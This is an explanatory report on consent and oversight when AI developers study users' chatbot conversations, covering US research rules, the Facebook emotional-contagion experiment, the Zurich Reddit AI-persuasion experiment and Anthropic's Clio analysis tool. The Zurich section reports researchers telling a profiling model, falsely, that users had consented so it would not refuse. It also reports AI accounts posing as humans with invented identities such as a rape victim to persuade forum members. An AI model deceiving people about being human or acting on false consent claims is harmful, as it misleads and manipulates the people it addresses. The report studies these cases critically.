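# Consent and Oversight When AI Developers Study Users' Conversations for Safety

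## What developers do with conversations, and the rules that might apply

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on its developer's computers, so the developer receives every message a user types and sends back every answer. Developers usually store both. The stored text, with any account data attached to it, is a conversation log. Logs from a model in public use are production data, as opposed to test prompts that engineers write. Safety research studies how a model misbehaves or harms people, in order to reduce both. Production data matter for this research because users run into failures that nobody thought to test for.

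Real users also confide in chatbots. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). They found that 47% had asked it for health or wellness advice, 35% had discussed their finances and about a quarter had sought mental health support. Chatbot conversations were sensitive or highly sensitive according to 82% of respondents. Respondents ranked them as more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than phone calls. *Counsel for Anthropic, OpenAI flag privacy tradeoffs in AI safety* (Whitford, 2026) reports that Mengyi Xu, product counsel at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, counted the conflict between making a product safe and respecting its users' privacy among the "hardest questions" that come up in the job every day.

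### Six uses of a log

Developers use conversation logs for at least six purposes. The first is catching abuse. For example, an automatic filter flags an account whose owner keeps asking for help with fraudulent emails, an employee reads the exchange, and the company closes the account. The second is counting what people do, which is much less personal. An analyst might want to know what share of conversations concern tax returns, without caring whose taxes they are. The third is measuring the model's misbehaviour. A researcher might sample medical conversations and work out how often the model agreed with a false belief because the user seemed attached to it.

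In human rating, a paid reader sees a real exchange and marks which of two possible answers is better. In training, the developer uses logs or ratings to adjust the model, which may permanently retain some trace of them. Experiments differ from all of these uses because the developer does something to the users. For example, half of them might get a version that suggests a break after two hours while the other half get the old version, and the developer compares how the two groups behave.

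A single log can serve all of these purposes. Suppose a woman asks whether she may double her dose of sleeping pills. The filter flags her message as a possible sign of self-harm, and an analyst counts it as a health question. A researcher finds the answer wrong and includes it in an error rate. A rater marks a better answer, and the developer trains the next model on it. The woman may also have been in a test group. Once the conversation is stored, someone needs only access to it to use it for another purpose.

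The word "safety" could cover most of that list, but the consequences differ. Closing an account affects one named person, measuring an error rate affects nobody in the sample, and training can leave traces that the company cannot easily remove. Someone who reads in a privacy policy that the company uses conversations "for safety" therefore learns little about which of these will happen. In this report, safety research excludes pursuing individual rule-breakers and improving the product generally, although the same team may do all three.

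### Asking, telling, and doing neither

Informed consent is agreement that a person gives in advance, knowing what the researchers will do and free to refuse without penalty. Researchers can get it for chat logs. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of how students use ChatGPT, researchers asked students for their entire chat histories. An online form explained the study's purpose, the data requested, the main risk (that something in the conversations might leak) and the right to withdraw at any time. Only students who clicked "I Agree" received the instructions for exporting their data.

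Notice is weaker than consent because the company tells people what it does without waiting for an answer. Under an opt-out, the company uses people's data unless they change a setting, so it treats everyone who leaves the setting alone as having given permission, including those who never saw it. A waiver of consent also lets researchers go ahead without asking, but someone other than the researchers has to grant it.

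In the United States, the ethics board that reviews research on people is called an institutional review board, or IRB. Researchers describe their study to the board before they start, and the board approves it, demands changes or refuses. *Protection of Human Subjects*, a part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the board to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no other tie to the institution. Members may not review a project in which they have a conflicting interest. The board checks that the researchers have kept risks low, that the likely benefits and knowledge justify the remaining risks, that subjects are chosen fairly, and that the plan protects privacy. If the board refuses a study, the institution's managers cannot overrule it.

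The board should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying what the study finds, a limit that matters for AI. In reviewing a study of manipulative chatbots, it would consider whether the study might hurt the people whose logs the researchers read, but not whether a developer could use the results to build a more manipulative chatbot.

### The Common Rule

These requirements come from the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects. It dates from 1991, and federal agencies last revised it substantially in 2017. Whether it covers a study of conversation logs depends on several definitions.

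The work must be research, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Closing a fraudster's account is not research, but measuring how often a model gives dangerous medical advice in order to publish the rate very probably is. The study must also concern a living person in one of two ways. The first is that the researcher gathers information through an intervention or interaction. "Intervention" includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes, so it covers an experiment on what users see. The second is that the researcher uses identifiable private information. This is information that people gave for a particular purpose, reasonably expecting that it would not become public, and the researcher knows or could readily discover whose it is. A chat log tied to an account fits that description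 well.

If the rule applies, researchers need informed consent unless a board waives it. The board must find, and put on record, that all of the following hold:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no greater harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations.
2. The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
3. If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do it without the identifiers.
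4. The waiver will not adversely affect the rights and welfare of the subjects.
5. Whenever appropriate, the researchers will give the subjects further information afterwards.

A study of a million stored conversations would easily pass the second test, because researchers could not interview a million people to get their consent. The third is harder to pass, because most questions about a model's behaviour can be answered without the user's name. The first is open to dispute. Reading a log does nothing to the user, but a leaked conversation about an affair or an overdose could do more harm than anything in an ordinary week, so the risk depends on how well the researchers protect the text. On the fifth, a company would find it hard to argue that telling users afterwards was impracticable, because it can reach them all with one message.

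The rule also allows "broad consent", which superficially resembles a chatbot's terms of service. A person agrees once to the storage of identifiable information and its use in later studies that have not yet been designed. But the researchers must describe the kinds of research, say how long they will keep the data, promise that refusal carries no penalty, and warn the person that they might have declined some of the studies had they known about them. If someone refuses broad consent, no board may waive consent for that person's data. Terms of service that users must accept before using a chatbot would fail on the no-penalty requirement alone.

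The Common Rule binds few AI developers because it covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. When a company uses its own money to study its own users, the rule ordinarily doesn't apply, even if a university would have to submit a similar study to a review board. A federal grant would bring the research under the rule, and state law may impose other duties. Otherwise, companies decide for themselves whether to require ethics review, and some have set up their own boards.

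Even a federally funded study of conversations might not be covered by the Common Rule. The rule does not cover research on information that is not identifiable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). It also exempts researchers who start from identifiable records but record their data without identities, provided they neither contact nor re-identify anyone. The same briefing leaves it to policymakers to decide whether the rule should cover the use of private information to develop AI. The US health department, HHS, is currently considering lighter review through wider exemptions for certain low-risk research. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from APLU, an association of public universities, lists the revision at the proposed-rule stage.

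European Union law requires a legal ground for any use of personal data, whether or not the use is research and regardless of who funds it. Consent is one such ground. Another is "legitimate interests", which depends on weighing the company's need against the person's interests.

### Removing the name, or reporting only the total

Much depends on whether information is identifiable, so this section follows one invented conversation through the two usual treatments. Marta Kowal, a nurse at the only dialysis clinic in her county, tells a chatbot that she set a machine wrongly last Tuesday. The patient fainted and recovered, and nobody noticed the mistake. She asks whether she must report it. The chatbot replies that she doesn't need to, since the patient is well.

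De-identification removes names, account numbers and similar identifiers and leaves the rest readable. Suppose a model talks a nurse named Marta Kowal out of reporting an error. After a program deletes her name, her account number and the name of the clinic, a researcher can still read exactly how the model persuaded her, which a safety team needs to know to fix the problem. But the text still mentions a nurse, a fainting patient, a Tuesday and the county's only dialysis clinic, so any of her colleagues would recognize her. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* involved a mild form of this problem. The students' exported conversations contained no email addresses or phone numbers, but the researchers judged them revealing enough to remove further details, and they collected no demographic data.

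Aggregation reports only patterns over many conversations. Marta's case becomes part of a statistic such as "in 3% of 20,000 conversations about mistakes at work, the model advised against reporting". Readers can't identify her from that, but they also can't see what the model wrote or check whether the 3% were bad answers. A person or program still had to read her words to count them, so aggregation protects her more from readers of the result than from whoever produced it.

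Under the Common Rule, information is identifiable if the researcher could "readily" work out whose it is. According to the Congressional Research Service, some commentators doubt that this test is still enough, because AI makes it easier to identify people in data that had seemed anonymous. The rule requires agencies to re-examine this definition at least every four years.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

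Helen Nissenbaum, a privacy theorist at Cornell Tech, thinks rules based on whether a person consented or could be identified leave out too much. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) restates her theory of contextual integrity, which defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which it takes place. For example, a patient may not mind her doctor showing her records to another doctor, but would be angry if he sold them to a marketing firm. Secrecy doesn't explain the difference, since a third party reads the file in both cases.

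To describe a flow of information, one has to name five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the condition under which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Consent is one such condition, as are "in confidence" and "required by law". This is why she objects to "notice and choice", the system of privacy policies and tick-boxes under which any practice is acceptable if the company announced it and the user could decline.

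In Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's step-by-step version, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, a flow of information can conform to the norms, breach one, or be covered by none. Chatbot logs often seem to be covered by none, because people use the same program as a search engine, a diary and a nurse, and those settings have very different norms about who else may read the information.

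Where a norm is missing or broken, the theory calls for a judgement about who gains and loses, about values such as fairness and autonomy, and about the purposes of the setting. Those purposes can count for or against safety research. Patients who fear exposure lie to their doctors, and a user who expects others to read her conversations may keep quiet about suicidal thoughts, which is bad for her and makes the data less reliable. But Nissenbaum accepts that public health officials may sometimes receive patients' information against the patients' wishes, because stopping contagion is among the purposes of medicine. That is probably the best precedent for studying harmful chatbots without asking each user. It is imperfect because a developer, unlike a health authority, sells the thing it is studying and so has a stake in the answer.

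The theory also works less well when a developer already holds the log. If a company moves a conversation from its abuse team to its training team, the use changes, but the five descriptions may hardly change. Nissenbaum reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add use as a sixth element, and that she is increasingly persuaded.

Tran and colleagues tested the framework with users. Each of their 300 respondents judged 30 short scenarios in which somebody received their ChatGPT conversations, with the recipient, purpose, content, safeguards and other details varied at random. Purpose had no detectable effect, and respondents rated "studying the risks of AI to society" no more favourably than personalised advertising. The recipient had no detectable effect either, although the framework gives recipients a lot of weight. Keeping people uninformed lowered the rating of appropriateness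 by about four points out of 100 compared with asking them first, and leaving names and personal details in the text lowered it by smaller amounts. Telling people without asking scored about as well as asking, although the paper's discussion stresses being asked.

The effects are small, and the scenarios were hypothetical. In all of them the conversations were "shared with" an organisation, which is not quite the same as a developer studying its own logs. Even so, the baseline scenario, in which users consented, were anonymous and had their personal details removed, scored only about 41. A developer cannot assume that users will accept the use of their conversations because the purpose is safety.

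Anyone judging a particular study, whatever its label, therefore has to ask what the developer did with the conversations, whose they were, what permission it had, and who checked the plan besides the people who wanted to carry it out. They also have to ask what the study found that test prompts or volunteers could not have shown, and how much it reduced privacy and trust.

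## Facebook in 2012 and Reddit in 2025: experiments on users who were not asked

Companies and universities were experimenting on unwitting users before chatbots existed, and two such experiments still shape the debate about studying conversations. In January 2012, Facebook changed what hundreds of thousands of people saw to find out whether this would change the emotions they expressed. From November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments in a Reddit debating forum, using accounts that passed for human. The Zurich experiment went worse than Facebook's, even though a committee reviewed it and no ethics board had taken responsibility for reviewing Facebook's.

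### A week of altered news feeds

Facebook users see their friends' posts mainly through the News Feed, which the company filters because friends post more than anyone can read. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock used this filter to test whether the emotions in posts spread to the people who read them. Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two were at Cornell University at the time. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) appeared in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences.

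The experiment ran from 11 to 18 January 2012 on 689,003 people. The only entry condition given in the paper was viewing Facebook in English. Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. Facebook then withheld some of their friends' positive posts from one group of users and some of their friends' negative posts from another. Each such post had a chance of between 10% and 90% of being withheld on a given viewing, depending on the user's ID number. It stayed visible on the friend's own page, and Facebook did not filter private messages.

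Each experimental group had its own control group, in which Facebook hid posts from users' feeds at random. The two groups needed separate controls because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones, so hiding a tenth of the positive posts removes about twice as many posts from a feed as hiding a tenth of the negative ones.

The researchers measured the share of emotional words in users' own posts, which totaled about 122 million words. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06 points. These effects are tiny. Users who posted anything wrote about 200 words each that week, so the largest difference amounts to one fewer positive word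 for every five people. People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote about 3% less overall, which was a more noticeable effect.

Nobody asked the users how they felt, so they may have matched their tone to a gloomier page without feeling any gloomier. We also can't tell from the average whether a few people who were already depressed were affected much more, and the entry condition did not exclude them. Kramer and colleagues argued that even a minute effect matters on a network of Facebook's size, because it adds up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That is a fair point, but the same reasoning makes it hard to call the possible harm negligible.

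### Whether anyone had agreed, or checked

The paper discusses consent very briefly. The authors considered the work consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy because software had counted the words and no researcher had seen any text. They wrote that every user had given informed consent by accepting that policy when opening an account.

People were angry because Facebook had tampered with their feeds to see whether it could shift their emotions. The fact that no researcher read the posts is a good reply to concerns about privacy, but it does not address this complaint. A policy about data would not lead users to expect such an experiment. The version in force in January 2012 did not even mention research; Facebook added the word a few months later. Users could refuse the policy only by giving up Facebook, and they did not know that an experiment was under way, so their acceptance was not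 informed consent.

Cornell's ethics board might have caught this. The authors told PNAS that the board had placed the experiment outside the university's programme for protecting research subjects because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. Cornell confirmed this, reasoning that its researchers had received only results, never data on individual users, and so had not themselves done research on people. Yet the paper credits all three authors with designing the study, though only Kramer with running it. The board therefore neither approved the experiment nor waived consent. Facebook, as a private company, was not subject to the Common Rule.

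PNAS requires authors to follow the Common Rule. In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that consent and a chance to opt out are best practice in most cases, but that Facebook had no obligation to provide them and the editors had thought it appropriate to publish the paper. He nevertheless called it a matter of concern that Facebook might not have fully followed those principles when it collected the data, though PNAS did not retract the paper.

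*Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019), a study of the public reaction, reports that one of the experiment's researchers received hundreds of worried emails. Facebook and the experiment's lead author both apologised, and their apologies showed that the outcry had surprised them. Facebook later set up an internal review process.

### The case for testing changes on people

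The bioethicist Michelle Meyer answered the critics that July, with other ethicists' support, as Relias Media's *Special Report* records. She pointed out that no neutral News Feed exists. Facebook decides every day what each person sees, and it keeps changing how it decides, for everyone and without asking. In 2012 it did not know how those decisions affected people's moods, so nobody could say beforehand which group in the experiment would do worse. Friends' good news might cheer readers up, or it might make their own lives seem poor by comparison, a possibility that Kramer and colleagues mention. If the second was true, Facebook was already making people miserable, and the users who saw fewer cheerful posts were better off.

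On this view, a company that imposes a change on everybody exposes them all to its possible harms and learns little, because it has nothing to compare the result with. A company that first tries the change on some users exposes fewer people and learns what the change does. Meyer called the habit of objecting only to the second company the "A/B illusion", after the A/B test, in which a company gives two versions of a product to two random groups. *Terracotta*, an article about software for classroom experiments, argues similarly that a teacher who tries something new on a whole class is running an uncontrolled experiment, with the same risk of giving pupils something inferior.

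Facebook would have faced no controversy if it had studied how to manipulate emotions purely for its own purposes, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed consent in social media research* (2014). It exposed itself to criticism by addressing a general scientific question and publishing the answer. Companies that conclude that publishing invites criticism will keep experimenting but stop publishing. That would be a loss for safety research, since outsiders often have no other way to learn that a product harms people.

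Meyer and six colleagues later tested whether people judge experiments this way, in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), also in PNAS. They ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants, on subjects from health care to self-driving cars. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to prevent infections when doctors insert tubes into patients' veins. Some participants read that he would print safety precautions on every doctor's badge, and others that he would display them on a poster in every treatment room. A third group read that he would assign patients at random to the badge or the poster, then adopt whichever saved more lives. Participants generally found both the badge and the poster appropriate, but they rated the comparison lower. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* cites this as a sign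 that A/B tests may make people uneasy even when the subject is uncontroversial. Professionals in the relevant fields showed the same pattern. Some participants apparently believed that the director needed consent to impose a policy on half the patients but not to impose it on all of them.

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn replied that averages can produce this pattern even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose half the participants love the badge and hate the poster, and the other half feel the reverse. Each policy then gets a middling average, but the experiment gets a lower one because everyone hates one of the two policies in it. Meyer's team answered with data from people who had rated all three options, many of whom still rated the experiment below the policy they liked least. The aversion therefore seems real, though comparing averages may exaggerate it.

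It is less clear how far this argument helps Facebook. The badge and the poster are both attempts to protect patients, and people accept either one. Few would accept it if Facebook announced that it was going to hide up to nine in ten of their friends' cheerful posts from every user, so people who object to its doing this to 155,000 users are not under the illusion. Meyer can reply, correctly, that the ordinary filter already hides posts on a huge scale, for reasons Facebook does not explain to its users. But that is as much a reason to object to the filter as to accept the experiment.

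The defence is weakest on Facebook's failure to tell users afterwards. Telling them in advance might have changed how they wrote, but a single message in February 2012, after the experiment had ended, would not have affected the results. Meyer's argument for testing gives no reason for omitting it. Most of the people whose feeds Facebook altered could have learned of the study only from the news, more than two years later, and even then they could not tell whether they had been in it.

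### AI accounts in a debating forum

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply persuasive awards it a "delta". Volunteer moderators run the forum, and their rules forbid undisclosed AI-generated content.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous summary by the Zurich team, describes a program that assigned each suitable new post at random to one of three treatments. In the first, language models saw only the post. In the second, they also saw the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, as guessed by another model from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, a model that the team had trained on earlier delta-winning comments wrote in the forum's style. The models produced 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model picked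 the best by knockout tournament. The team then posted the winner from one of its accounts after a delay, typically about 15 minutes, so that it would look human.

The researchers told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy, according to the instruction quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. This was false. The instruction was presumably meant to stop the model from refusing, and it suggests that the researchers knew informed consent would have made the profiling acceptable.

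The accounts also used invented identities. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and quoted a comment in which the supposed victim described the abuse in the first person. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments, and 43% of them claimed some identity or personal experience. The Zurich team maintained that a researcher had checked every comment for harm.

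By the team's figures, posters gave a delta to 18% of the personalised replies, 17% of those written from the post alone and 9% of those in the forum's style, against about 3% of human replies. These figures overstate the gap between AI and human replies. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478 because it dropped posts that were later deleted, and users who disliked the replies may have been more likely to delete their posts. The human figure also included every direct reply, however careless, while each AI reply had been chosen from 16 candidates in a tournament. The accounts earned 137 deltas across all 1,783 comments counted in The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, a rate of under 8%. The difference between 18% and 17% is well within the margin of error, so profiling people without their knowledge, the most intrusive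 step in the procedure, had no detectable benefit.

### What the Zurich committee did

The summary states that the university's ethics committee approved the study. According to Ho (2025) in *The Washington Post*, the committee had reviewed a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussion, and the Reddit experiment was one of the project's four studies. The university told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding. The team told participants nothing during the experiment and knowingly broke the forum's rules.

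The committee may not have reviewed the experiment that took place. The CMV Mod Team reported that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the committee had authorised to personalised ones without first consulting the committee. An American review board that found the same faults could have stopped the study.

The researchers' defence had some merit. Earlier experiments on AI persuasion had mostly used paid volunteers who knew they were being watched, and people may be harder or easier to persuade in ordinary life. Announcing the AI accounts would have ruined the test. Propagandists can secretly use AI accounts to persuade people without asking any committee, and the team reported that no forum member had ever suggested that its accounts were using AI.

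Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, accepts that researchers may sometimes go ahead without consent. In a Horizons interview, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), she said she would have checked that the risk was low, that no other method could answer the question and that the knowledge was worth it. She said researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission too, as a researcher who wants to study pupils asks the school. She thought the invented trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, but admitted that she might not have foreseen this.

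That admission matters for any review of research with language models, because these models generated their characters one comment at a time, after the committee had finished its work. An independent reviewer would have had to read the comments as they came out to catch the one written in the voice of a rape victim. Only the researchers were checking the comments, and they let that one through.

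The team wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university, which gave the principal investigator a formal warning but said it could not forbid publication. It added that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal. On 26 April the moderators told the forum. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands, and Reddit banned the accounts. The researchers then decided not to publish. The university opened an investigation and promised stricter reviews, including consultation with online communities before experiments.

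By then the results were public. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) links to a copy of the summary, and Reddit let the moderators release the AI comments that Jaidka and Ahmed later analysed. The moderators had wanted the findings withheld so that other researchers would have less to gain from intruding. Anyone can still read and cite the findings, even though the team lost its publication.

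The experiment may have harmed the forum as a whole more than the individual users who received replies. Retraction Watch quotes Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, who asked whether members would still trust that they were arguing with people. A loss of trust would also affect members the accounts never replied to, and asking each post's author for consent would not have prevented it.

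It is also not clear that the question required unwitting subjects. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, tested AI systems against champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and the AI was reliably more persuasive. Researchers can even study deliberate falsehood with willing participants. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers obtained consent, warned participants that they might read inaccurate information, did not hide that they were talking to an AI, and corrected the false claims before participants left.

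One later result partly supports the Zurich team. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by about one percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The Zurich team was therefore right that persuasion in everyday use can differ greatly from persuasion in a staged experiment. But Kalla measured the difference with a purpose-built chatbot, without entering anyone else's forum.

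### Changing what people see and reading what they wrote

A moderator of r/changemyview told Retraction Watch that the moderators gladly gave researchers data and help, particularly those who asked first, but that the Zurich team had crossed a line by manipulating members instead of observing them. The moderators contrasted the Zurich experiment with research by OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts.

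Observation can sometimes answer the same question as an experiment. A few months before the Facebook paper came out, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, including Kramer, studied emotional contagion among millions of Facebook users without altering anyone's feed, in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (2014). Rain changed the emotional tone of what people posted and what their friends wrote in cities where it was dry. The method assumes that rain affects the mood of friends in other cities only through these posts, an assumption that a randomised experiment does not need. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, likewise chose to observe Twitter users because manipulating content on that scale could have unknown consequences for them.

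Studying users' posts can cause harm even without an experiment. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper that its authors retracted after it distressed the community whose posts they studied. It also cites a 2021 survey of studies using Reddit data, in which only 13.9% mentioned an ethics board or anything similar.

A study can intervene in what users experience, read what they wrote, or do both. At Facebook, software altered the feeds and no researcher read a post. A safety researcher who reads stored chatbot conversations alters nothing. The Zurich team did both, using what people had written to try to influence them. Reading and intervening also require different protections. Removing names helps someone whose conversation a stranger will read, but it does nothing for someone whose feed has turned gloomy or who has just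 confided in a bot posing as a rape survivor. It matters more to them that researchers screen out vulnerable people, watch for harm and stop in time.

Chatbot developers can experiment on users or study stored logs. A developer that gives half its users a more affectionate model to see whether they grow dependent on it is in the same position as Facebook. Meyer's defence applies with some force, because developers often replace whole models, and each replacement changes how the chatbot talks to everyone. Studying stored logs is the kind of research the moderators could accept, but their reasoning does not automatically apply to chatbot logs, because they were sharing posts that members had written for the public, and conversations with a chatbot are private.

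Chatbot users also have no moderators. The members of r/changemyview learned of the experiment because the forum's volunteer moderators received the researchers' message, objected and told everyone. Each chatbot user talks to the program alone, so researchers have no users' representative to ask, and users are unlikely to find out about a study if the company doesn't tell them.

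## Anthropic's Clio: analysing conversations without people reading them

A company can study its users' conversations by paying people to read them, or by having a model read them and report only what many have in common. Anthropic built a tool for the second approach. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how Claude models read a large sample of stored conversations and sort them into topics, so that analysts see the topics and their sizes but none of the text. They compare the tool to Google Trends, which shows what the public searches for without showing who searched. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in 2026, though researchers mostly still call it Clio.

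Such a list of topics may reveal uses that nobody had thought to test for. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, and nobody has to spend the day reading distressing material.

### One conversation, stage by stage

Suppose Marta Kowal, the fictional dialysis nurse whom a chatbot advised not to report her mistake, had been talking to Claude, and her conversation is among a million that Anthropic picks at random.

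Clio begins by extracting "facets", which are answers to fixed questions about each conversation. An ordinary program can answer some of these, such as how many messages there are. For open questions, such as what the user is asking for, a small model (Claude 3 Haiku in 2024) reads the whole conversation and answers in at most two sentences. Its instructions forbid names, places and all other proper nouns. For Marta, it might write that the user asked whether a healthcare worker must report an equipment error after the patient recovered. That answer omits her name and the county, but it could easily have included the word "dialysis", which isn't a proper noun.

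Another program turns that sentence into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. The numbers work like a position on a map, where sentences with similar meanings are close together. Clio then groups these positions with a standard algorithm called k-means. The analyst picks the number of groups, k, and the algorithm places that many centres on the map. It assigns each position to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the positions assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Marta's question probably lands near those of a pharmacist who mislabelled a bottle and a carer who forgot a dose. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because abusers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

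Clio discards any group, or cluster, that contains too few conversations or too few different accounts. It needs both limits because one anxious person might have a hundred conversations about the same thing. Clio would probably discard a cluster made up only of dialysis nurses but keep one of health workers worried about their mistakes.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then receives 50 randomly chosen summaries from the cluster, which may not include Marta's, and 50 from just outside it for contrast. It writes a two-sentence description of the cluster and a name of at most ten words, again without private details. The name might be "Advise healthcare workers on reporting their own errors".

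In the last check, a model acting as privacy auditor scores each name and description from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the text could identify a person or a very small group, 2 means it could identify a particular organisation or community, and 3 means it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Clio removes everything that scores below 3. The scale measures only whether readers could identify someone, so a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts scores 5 in the auditor's instructions.

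Clio also sorts the clusters into a hierarchy, which analysts browse as a map or a tree. An analyst who clicks on Marta's cluster sees its name, description and size, and can break it down by language or conversation length.

The analyst does not learn that Claude told a nurse to keep quiet about an error, which a safety researcher would most want to know. Clio was extracting what users ask for, so it left out Claude's reply at the first stage. To find that reply, an analyst would have to think to ask whether the assistant had advised against reporting a mistake. Clio is better at finding unexpected topics than unexpected behaviour by the model.

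### How far to trust the patterns

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on conversations whose subjects they already knew. They had a model write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 broad subjects, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set covering 18 harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which probably made some of the test conversations worse as well as the sorting.

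Reviewers also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries. Anthropic's filters had flagged half of the conversations as possibly harmful, and the other half were a random draw from Free and Pro users. The summaries were accurate in 96% of cases, and most of the errors came from long conversations that covered several topics. Clio normally spares staff from reading conversations, but this check required people to read about a hundred that were chosen at random.

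These tests concern topics, but many safety questions are about conduct, including those behind Anthropic's later study of disempowerment, and the evidence for those is weaker. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), each used about 250,000 conversations to study their own questions. Anthropic cautions in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that a model required to name a problem in every conversation will name one, even where Claude behaved well. The prompts that produce cluster names also favour clear descriptions of harm, so a correct answer without hedging can be labelled "overconfidence". The 2024 accuracy tests did not cover questions about the model's behaviour or the user's feelings,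 and Anthropic recommends against using clusters to measure how common a harm is.

Such errors are hard to catch, because the researchers can't open the conversations behind a cluster. The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations, which are less casual. Anthropic withdrew the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the model.

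The pilot still gave outsiders answers they could not have got from public data. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. Anthropic could check the groups' write-ups for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and anything that would help rule-breakers, but it could not block findings for being unflattering.

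### From a pattern back to an account

Anthropic also runs Clio to enforce its rules, with different protections. For these safety runs, staff switch off the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy auditor, and they can link the results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report that only a small number of authorised employees can see these results. In a safety run, Marta's conversation could therefore appear in a cluster of two or three, and its privacy would depend on the access rules.

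When a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the Trust and Safety team investigate by opening conversations from it in a secure environment and examining the accounts. They remove accounts that have broken the rules. Anthropic does not automatically remove accounts based on a cluster.

In one case Clio showed a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on a single topic, coming from many accounts. No single conversation broke a rule, so a filter that checked them one at a time would have passed them all, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam. Staff found another network the same way, with many accounts using an identical elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. They also caught people reselling access to Claude.

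Clio also helped Anthropic correct its automatic filters. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate half a million conversations for how concerning they were, and compared these ratings with the filters' decisions, cluster by cluster. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the filters wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details, and Dungeons & Dragons players who were discussing how much damage their characters could do. The filters also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This research doesn't require names, and it benefits ordinary users because reviewers see fewer innocent conversations.

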